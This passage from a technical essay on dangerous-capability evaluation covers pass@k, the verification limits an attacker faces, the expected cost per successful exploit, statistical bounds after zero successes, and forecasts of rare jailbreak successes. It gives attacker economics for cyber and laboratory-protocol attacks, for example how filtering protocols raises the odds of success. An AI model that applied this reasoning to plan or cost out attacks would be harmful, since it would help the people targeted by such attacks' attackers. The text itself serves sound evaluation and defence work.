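This conclusion holds only if the searcher must keep the first result he accepts. If he can discover that it doesn't work and continue searching, each wrong acceptance leads to a failed trial, but he can still succeed later.

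### Better judges and more convincing errors

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. They found flawed reasoning behind correct answers in every type of model and search method they studied, and pass@k was especially vulnerable to this problem. Such flaws matter to anyone who needs the steps to be correct, such as a person following a laboratory protocol.

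AI judges make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several. On the MATH500 problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Extra judges can even make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct answers, and a third of the wrong answers fool any given judge 75% of the time while the others never do. A single judge would accept 25% of wrong answers. A majority vote of a very large panel would accept nearly all the correct answers and nearly all of that third of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 78% with one judge to 75% with the panel.

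In Iyengar's data, real judges met the condition for this kind of harm on MATH500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Repeated judging should help when judges' errors are mostly random. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria all made an AI judge better at assessing long agent runs, which improved best-of-n selection.

Iyengar also confirmed that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. About 29% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

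*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin et al., 2026) separated agent runs that never produced a correct answer from runs that produced one but submitted something else. Its scaffold has workers that attempt the task and a controller that assesses the results and assigns more work. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' own confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time (chance is 50%), while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

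The final choice improved less consistently. On the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, the controller's choice with GPT-5.5 beat a random pick from the last round of candidates by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a simpler agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on another benchmark, the simpler agent chose slightly better.

### What feedback adds

A verifier can also guide a search in progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without feedback on each submission. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the run.

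| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. With or without feedback, a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so the evaluator, not the searcher, picks out the correct submission. The comparison therefore shows only how feedback changes the search.

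Feedback helped most on the exam, where a real user would be least likely to have it. Without feedback, 98% of runs on the exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can prompt it to try another. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the models could run code, which presumably gave them some of the same information.

When only the first or last submission counts, the evaluator no longer helps by picking out a correct one from several. Scoring this way lowered success rates most on HealthBench and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had found it. In a small pilot, using an AI to choose the submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user without the answer key may be able to replace part of the evaluator's help with another model.

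The evaluator's grader can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI grader accepted one of 2,186 incorrect submissions, a rate of about 0.05%. If such errors were independent, a model that never answers correctly would have a 0.5% chance of an apparent success in 10 attempts and a 4.9% chance in 100. The errors clustered on a few questions, so the inflation is probably smaller. Still, a single success after hundreds of attempts is worth checking by hand.

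### What an attacker can check

Pass@k reasonably represents an attacker who can test every result easily and privately, using a test whose false-positive rate is far below the model's success rate. How closely a real attacker fits this description depends on what he wants from the model.

| What the model produces | How the attacker can check it | What pass@k tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit for software he can install himself | He runs it on his own machine | His approximate chance of getting a working exploit |
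| An exploit he can test only on a guarded network | He runs it and may raise an alarm | His chance of success if he gets *k* tries before the defenders react |
| A harmful answer from a model with safeguards | He can see a refusal but may miss an error | His chance of getting an answer, if the grader counts only refusals as failures |
| A laboratory protocol | He spends weeks and materials on it, or asks an expert | His chance of success if he can try *k* protocols in the laboratory |
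| An answer to an expert question | He often has only his own judgement | Whether someone with the answer key could find a correct answer among *k* |

For an exploit, false positives come mainly from differences between the attacker's copy of the software and the real target. If an exploit works on the copy but fails on the target, the attacker can usually generate another, so the low limits on useful attempts that Stroebl and colleagues found don't apply.

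A faulty laboratory protocol may look as convincing as a working one to someone with modest training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 protocols, each with a 1% chance of working, and the attacker has time to try five. An evaluator who could recognise a working protocol on sight would almost certainly find one, so pass@1,000 would be close to 100%. An attacker who can't tell which protocols work and picks five at random has a 4.9% chance of picking at least one that does.

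Now suppose he has an expert or another AI model that accepts every working protocol and rejects 90% of the faulty ones. About 9% of the accepted protocols work, so five trials give him a 38% chance of success, up from 4.9% but still far below pass@1,000. The ability to spot faulty protocols is therefore dangerous even in a model that rarely writes a good one. An evaluator could test for it by giving the model a mix of sound and faulty protocols and measuring how well it tells them apart.

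Evaluators can also vary the verifier. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) evaluates a programming system with no filter, with artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and with real test suites. An equivalent test for a dangerous capability would let a novice, an expert and an AI judge each choose from the same set of results, and count a success only if the chosen result is correct. The difference between their success rates and pass@k would show how much of the score depends on knowledge that only the evaluator has.

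## The expected cost of a success

An attacker who can recognise a working result can keep making attempts until one succeeds, and the question is then how much he will have to spend. If *c* is the average cost of an attempt and *p* is the single-attempt success rate, the expected cost per success is

*c* / *p*

To see why, suppose a failed attempt costs *f* on average and a successful one costs *s*. With independent attempts, the attacker makes 1/*p* attempts on average. The last one succeeds, so (1 − *p*)/*p* of them fail, and he pays

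*s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p* = (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) / *p*

The bracket on the right is the average cost of an attempt, *c*. An evaluator can estimate the ratio by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio to compare models on ordinary benchmark questions. The ratio is infinite if the model never succeeds. The paper also compares it with the price of hiring a human expert, who is assumed to be right nearly every time. This comparison is useful for attacks too, because a model that costs $5,000 per success saves no money for an attacker who can hire a willing expert for $2,000.

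### Irregular's proposal

Irregular proposed using the expected cost of a success in dangerous capability evaluations in December 2025. Its *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a 1% success rate sounds like low capability, but at $1 per run, a success costs only $100 on average. It gives two examples from tests of a leading model. One challenge involved a misused cryptographic scheme, and the other required moving between machines on a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw.

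| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Budget for a 95% chance of success | $667 | $2,853 |

The first four rows are from Irregular, and the last follows from them. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a low success rate still means a manageable cost.

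Successful runs are cheap because they stop at the goal, while failed ones often continue to the limit. But an attacker also has to pay for the failures that come before a success. On the cryptography challenge, there would be about 58 of these on average before the successful run, which cost $2.87.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give a more extreme example. Their model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the thousand runs they made cost just under $20,000 in total. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, and if all of those count as successes, each success cost a few hundred dollars.

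The expected cost is also a poor guide to how much money an attacker should set aside. When *p* is small, an attacker who sets aside only the expected cost of one success has about a 37% chance of getting none. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts, or about three times the expected cost. The multiple is smaller when success is common. At *p* = 50%, the attacker needs five attempts, or 2.5 times the expected cost.

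Irregular doesn't say how many runs its two cases involved. One success in 59 runs would give a success rate of 1.7%, and one in 24 would give 4.16% or 4.17%, depending on rounding. If each case rests on a single success, slightly worse luck would have left no successes to calculate a cost from, and the true costs per success could be far from $224 and $965.

### How the cut-off changes the figure

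On the network challenge, failed runs cost about $42 on average, nearly six times as much as successful ones. If every successful run cost less than $8, an attacker who stopped each run at $8 would have spent at most $192 per success, a fifth of Irregular's figure. The attacker couldn't know in advance where to stop but could learn it from experience. An evaluator who sets a very high limit on each run may therefore make the attack look more expensive than it is.

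A limit that is too tight has the same effect. Suppose an evaluator tests one model on one task with three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| Middle | $8 | 20% | $40 |
| Late | $35 | 30% | $117 |

Moving from the early to the middle cut-off adds $7 to the cost of the average attempt and 19 percentage points to the success rate, so each additional success costs about $37. The average cost per success therefore falls from its existing level of $100. Moving to the late cut-off adds another $27 but only 10 points, so each additional success costs $270 and the average rises.

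An attacker can use the same reasoning to decide when to abandon an attempt. At $40 per success, each dollar spent on new attempts buys 0.025 successes on average. Continuing the current attempt is therefore worthwhile only while the next dollar gives it more than a 2.5% chance of succeeding. If that chance stays constant throughout an attempt, the cost per success is the same whenever the attacker stops.

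In their joint study of larger budgets, AISI and Irregular measured curves of this shape on subsets of difficult challenges. As they allowed more tokens or turns, cost per success first fell and then rose. They had expected the rise, because continuing a run after a fatal mistake adds cost without adding successes. At the largest budgets, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

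Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, give a smaller example from Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. They ran DeepSeek v4 Flash with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what the results would have been with a cap of $0.80. The higher cap raised the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, but also raised the reported cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Irregular's. Kassianik and colleagues made three attempts at each challenge, and their totals evidently cover all three, since otherwise some models would have spent more than the cap allowed. But they divide the total by the average number of challenges solved in one pass. Dividing by the number of successful attempts instead gives about $0.34 and $0.48 per success. The extra successes at the higher cap cost about $1.50 each.

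AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the lowest point on the curve, to avoid overestimating the cost of an attack. That point suits an attacker who can retry freely. An attacker with only one attempt would prefer the late cut-off in the example, because it gives a 30% chance of success rather than 20%. An evaluator testing whether a model can solve a task at all should also go past the lowest point, since models solve some tasks only in very long runs.

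### Averages over several tasks

Suppose every attempt costs $1, and a model always solves an easy task but solves a hard one 1% of the time. After 100 attempts at each, it has about 101 successes for $200, or $1.98 per success. The hard task alone costs $100 per success, so the pooled figure is no use for estimating the cost of solving it.

Refusals make this worse because they cost little. On Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the challenge in the other 11, a success rate of 9.4%. Kassianik and colleagues report a cost of $0.42 per solve for this model, by far the lowest in their table. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt, so it has no cost per success.

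Evaluators can instead calculate the cost for each task and average the results, but then a single unsolved task makes the average infinite. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 avoids this by including only solved challenges. It reports Irregular's figures of $10.80 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. An average over only solved challenges can rise when a model improves. If a new model solves everything the old one did at the same cost, and also solves one very hard challenge for $2,000, its average will be higher.

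Later reports give different kinds of cost, which readers could easily confuse. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model's cost per success on Irregular's long attack scenarios was lower than GPT-5.4's by a factor of 2.7. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, a factor of 2.9, so the saving seems to have come almost entirely from fewer failures rather than cheaper attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. For GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reports only that successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same token prices. Its cost per success probably fell too, since it succeeded more often, but readers can't work out by how much from the cost of successful runs alone.

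### When another attempt is worth the money

Whether $965 is a lot depends on what the attacker gains. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, modelled Bonneau's ideal attacker working offline for profit. He stops when another guess would cost more than it returns on average. Let *v* be the value of a cracked password, *k* the cost of a guess, and *h* the chance that the next guess is right, given that all the earlier ones were wrong. With a fixed value per password, he continues while *hv* is greater than *k*, or equivalently while

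*v* > *k*/*h*

The right-hand side is the expected cost per success at his current chance of success. It rises as he moves on to rarer passwords, so he may eventually give up. But when a model makes independent attempts, a failure doesn't change *p*, so if the first attempt is worth its cost, every later one is too. A rational attacker who knows *p* therefore either never starts or continues until he succeeds.

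In practice the attacker doesn't know *p*, the success rate per attempt, and each failure is evidence that the task may be impossible for his model. Suppose he thinks half of his targets have a 5% success rate per attempt and the other half can't be broken. An attempt costs $10 and a success is worth $1,000, so an attempt is worth making only if it has at least a 1% chance of success. His first attempt on a target has a 2.5% chance. After 28 failures, the chance that the target is breakable has fallen from 50% to 19% and the next attempt has less than a 1% chance, so he moves on. If he does this for every target, he would break into 76% of the breakable ones.

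Blocki and colleagues used black-market prices of about $0.70 to $1.20 per Yahoo password and concluded that a rational attacker would crack at least 51% of Yahoo passwords. They estimated that hash functions requiring a lot of memory, which make each guess more expensive, could bring the share below 22.2%. They also allowed for diminishing returns, since selling more passwords lowers their price and using more of them makes the company more likely to notice the theft. A secret software flaw probably also loses value with use, since each use gives defenders a chance to discover it.

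Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost and return of using AI agents to exploit smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. They ran the tests only in simulation. A GPT-5 agent made one attempt at each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. The attempts cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each on average, and two produced working exploits.

That comes to $1,738 per success. Revenue averaged $1,847, so the average profit was $109 per exploit. The larger of the two exploits was worth about $2,500, less than the total cost, so the agent would have lost money if it had missed either one. Most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, many of which may have had no profitable flaw. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to do better by screening out such contracts first.

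### Attackers the measure fits, and others

Irregular recommends the measure mainly for attackers with limited resources who can choose among many targets, retry without much consequence, and accept that most attempts will fail. It acknowledges that the measure fits poorly when a skilled group, often working for a state, attacks one particular system and can't risk detection.

Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker is about ten times as likely to be shut out as to succeed, so his chance of ever breaking into this system is only 9.2%, however much money he has. If he moves to a similar target whenever he is shut out, his expected cost per success is still $100. The $100 figure is therefore accurate for a criminal who will accept any victim, but badly misleading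 for a spy who needs to break into one particular system.

Even the criminal may lose something each time he triggers an alert, and he triggers 9.9 alerts per success on average. If each one costs him $1,000 in servers and accounts that he has to replace, a success costs about $10,000, of which only $100 goes to the model.

Some attacks allow only one try, which is why buyers of exploits care so much about stability, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. But an attacker can fail a hundred times on his own copy of the software without anyone noticing, then use the finished exploit once. Expected cost per success is therefore a suitable measure for developing an exploit, but success in using it depends on how often the finished exploit works. Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable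 exploit for a browser flaw, where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

Changing prices make dollar costs hard to compare over time. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. A price cut increases risk even though the model is no more skilled, because more people can afford the attack. Costs also fall when models use fewer tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models.

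For biological and chemical weapons, running the model may be the smallest expense. Suppose a protocol costs $1 to generate and has a 1% chance of working, and each laboratory trial costs $2,000. A success then costs about $200,000 on average, of which $100 is for running the model. If the attacker first uses a filter that keeps every working protocol and rejects 90% of the faulty ones, the average cost falls to about $22,000. Evaluators who count only tokens would miss nearly all of the cost and of the filter's benefit.

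### The HAWK attack

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the cost of one success, an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was under consideration as a US standard. One researcher, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

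The expected cost per success is $100,000 only if such searches always succeed. If one in three succeeds, it is $300,000. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on an improved attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It then tried other targets and found only limited improvements against several of them, including the SHA-1 hash function. It gives no costs for this later work and doesn't say how many searches found nothing, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

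The $100,000 also leaves out people's time. The researcher on HAWK worked with Claude over a week, mostly on project management. This researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to verify because the researchers could run it from start to finish. They couldn't run the AES attack, which would require an impossible amount of data, and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check it and write it up. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000.

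The result was also not worth $100,000 to a criminal, because nobody had deployed HAWK and its larger versions remained impractical to break. For the smallest version, the result reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

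## What few runs, or no successes, say about many attempts

An evaluator can't calculate a cost per success if the model never succeeds, as happened when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest cyber range. The model may be incapable of the task, or it may just have had too few attempts. Repeated failures still put an upper limit on the success rate, but that limit is higher than many people would expect.

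### Zero successes in *n* attempts

If the single-attempt success rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* would make such a record very unlikely, so the evaluator can rule out every value that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 3%. Here, 95% confidence means that, whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time.

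An attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Putting the bound on *p* into this formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*) for the whole campaign.

| Failures observed | Bound for 1 attempt | Bound for 10 attempts | Bound for 100 | Bound for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% |
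| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

Even if all 100 test attempts fail, a campaign of 1,000 attempts could still be almost certain to succeed. To bound the campaign's chance of success at 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs *n* failures and no successes, where 0.05^(1,000/*n*) = 0.99. This gives *n* ≈ 298,000, or about 300 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's runs at its largest budgets, these tests would cost about $3 million.

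An evaluator who already had reason to doubt the capability can conclude more, but only because of her prior opinion. Suppose she thought it equally likely that the task was impossible for the model and that the model had a 1% success rate per attempt. After 100 failures, the probability that the model has the 1% rate falls from 50% to 27%. A model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, so a campaign of that size still has about a 27% chance of success.

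Adding up failures across tasks can hide a task on which the model sometimes succeeds. Ten failures on each of 30 tasks make 300 failures, which bound the average success rate over those tasks at 1%. But a model that succeeded 10% of the time on one task and never on the others could easily produce the same record. If that one task is the one an attacker cares about, the low average is not very reassuring.

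### Why the hardest tasks govern large attempt budgets

When a model succeeds on some tasks, an evaluator can try to extrapolate from the successes. Researchers have noticed that the share of tasks left unsolved after *k* attempts often follows a power law, roughly proportional to *k*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. On any single task, though, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that every attempt has failed is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law.

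Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. Suppose the success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average chance that *k* attempts all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

| Attempts | Chance that a task with *p* = 1% is still unsolved | Average over evenly spread tasks |
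|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.10% |

The average falls slowly because it depends on harder and harder tasks as attempts increase. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly all tasks with success rates well above 1/*k*, and those still unsolved mostly have rates around 1/*k* or lower. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1 in *k* tasks have rates that low. More generally, if the share of tasks with a rate below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ when *x* is small, the unsolved share falls like *k*⁻ᵇ. With *b* = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law at large *k* occurs only if success rates among the hardest tasks follow this pattern.

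They checked the explanation on two datasets. In one, the small Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems, and in the other, attackers repeatedly tried to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Failures fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average fell faster than a power law. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

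The easy tasks are therefore nearly irrelevant to an evaluator who wants to know pass@k at large *k*. Whether a model solves a task 25% or 75% of the time makes no difference to pass@1,000. The evaluator needs to know how many tasks have success rates of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and a handful of runs provides very little information about that.

### Predicting pass@k from small samples

Kazdan and colleagues found that the obvious way to extrapolate, extending a straight line through the measured results on logarithmic scales, often worked badly and could predict success rates above 100%. The points on the plot come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much more precise than others. The curve may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of *k* beyond those measured.

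They instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely and calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. The parameter α controls how many tasks are very hard. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same distribution to show that the chance of no success in *n* attempts falls in proportion to *n*⁻ᵅ when *n* is large, so the smaller α is, the more slowly further attempts reduce the share of unsolved tasks.

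Fitting the whole distribution also deals with the problem, described in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, that measured success rates mix real differences between tasks with the noise of a few runs. If a model had a 20% success rate on every task, five attempts per task would still produce no successes on about a third of them. An evaluator who took those zeros literally would conclude that those tasks were impossible for the model.

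Kazdan and colleagues also changed which tasks get the attempts. Their rule gives each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the fewest attempts. For one simple estimator, they proved that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹. That number is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*), so an evaluator interested in pass@1,000 would learn most from tasks that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

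They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 items. They predicted pass@k for *k* between 100 and 10,000 from a total of 10 to 10,000 attempts. Their predictions were the closest to the true values across models and datasets, while the earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of tasks. That benefit was large in simulations with many easy tasks and a few very hard ones, but hard to isolate in the real data.

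Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions and add margins of error. They used 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per task. From only five of the attempts at each task, they estimated pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. Their average error was 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions and 4.8 to 6.6 points on two smaller collections of mathematics problems. Putting the observed success rates directly into the formulas gave errors of 13 to 15 points.

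The margins of error were realistic but wide. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models but spanned 25 to 30 points. Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct, unbiased estimate when each task has at least *k* attempts, and their own method when it has fewer and for calculating margins of error.

### What more tasks can't make up for

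All these forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that *n* runs per task generally don't determine pass@k for *k* larger than *n*, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Expanding (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives powers of *p* up to *p*ᵏ, but counts from *n* runs determine only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ⁿ.

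In a small example, two models each get three runs per task. Model A has a success rate of 25% on half the tasks and 75% on the other half. Model B never solves one eighth of the tasks, always solves another eighth, and succeeds half the time on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0 successes in 3 runs | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Tasks with 1 success | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Tasks with 2 successes | 28.1% | 28.1% |
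| Tasks with 3 successes | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| pass@10 | 97.2% | 87.4% |
| pass@100 | 100% | 87.5% |

We couldn't distinguish models A and B with three runs per task, even on a million tasks. With a fourth run per task we could, but only barely, because the share of tasks without a success would be 16.0% for A and 17.2% for B.

Singh and Singh used the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published to work out which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of 16 runs per problem. They assumed no noise from the limited number of problems. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest compatible rate was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 runs per problem, the range for the two mathematics combinations shrank to about 3%.

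Tasks with success rates between about 1/*k* and 1/*n* cause the trouble, because the model rarely succeeds at them in the evaluation but usually would at least once in the attack. With 10 runs and a threat of 1,000 attempts, that means rates between 0.1% and 10%. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The beta forecast understated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The error was only about 0.2 percentage points of pass@k, which an evaluator could ignore when measuring the average but not when assessing that particular problem.

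On 87 of 140 competitive programming problems, the model never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, but its true success rate on them may still be above zero. If it is zero, the average failure rate across all 140 problems at 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. A standard correction that allows for small, unseen success rates lowers this to 67.8%.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Attackers can also vary their requests instead of repeating one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt in a test set produces a harmful output, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, so the forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities observed.

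The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values of −log(−log *p*) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If the highest probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, this means *k* shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). *k* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the best of 10,000 should work about 0.2% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%.

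Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Because 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been much further off to produce that average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

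In most of these tests, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, so the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but a real attacker would adapt. Applying it to cyberattacks would also take a lot of compute, since estimating a success rate for each of hundreds of prompts might require tens of thousands of long agent runs.

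### Milestones and expert help

Another approach is to divide a rare success into more common steps. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for tasks that their agents never completed. They split a task into milestones, ran the agent on each one from a prepared starting state, and multiplied the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred runs of the whole task would almost certainly all fail, but a hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone.

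Expert best-of-N estimates the success rate for milestones that the agent couldn't pass. The agent proposes several next steps, and an expert reviews them from most to least probable and picks the first one that would help. Picking the *i*th proposal multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so an agent that needs more help gets a lower estimate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that the agents, mostly using GPT-4o, could sometimes complete. It used 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks,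 and the milestone method consistently underestimated success.

The estimates were too low because agents found other routes. An agent may complete some steps in a different order, skip a milestone, or take an approach that nobody anticipated. Agents found other routes even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a strict sequence of steps, so the problem is probably worse for tasks like breaking into a network, where there are often several ways in.

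Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were too low for every task. The method halves the estimate at each step, even if the expert always picks the agent's first proposal. An agent that needs no help on ten easy steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, although it might succeed nearly every time.

### What a failed attempt erases

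Milestone results usually describe single tries, while an attacker can make many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what a record with no successes implies about a longer campaign. They reanalysed a task from Phuong and colleagues' study in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. A try here means an attempt at one milestone, not a complete run.

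The calculation uses 97.5% confidence, which rules out success rates that would give 40 failures less than a 1 in 40 chance. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate not ruled out for each is 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Forty failures of the complete task would bound its success rate only at 8.8%. The lower bound of 0.006% depends on assuming that the agent has to pass four separate obstacles.

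How many tries are safe depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. Such a run can start in at most *B* − 3 places in *B* tries, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof extended the limit to 185, and at 186 the risk can exceed 1%.

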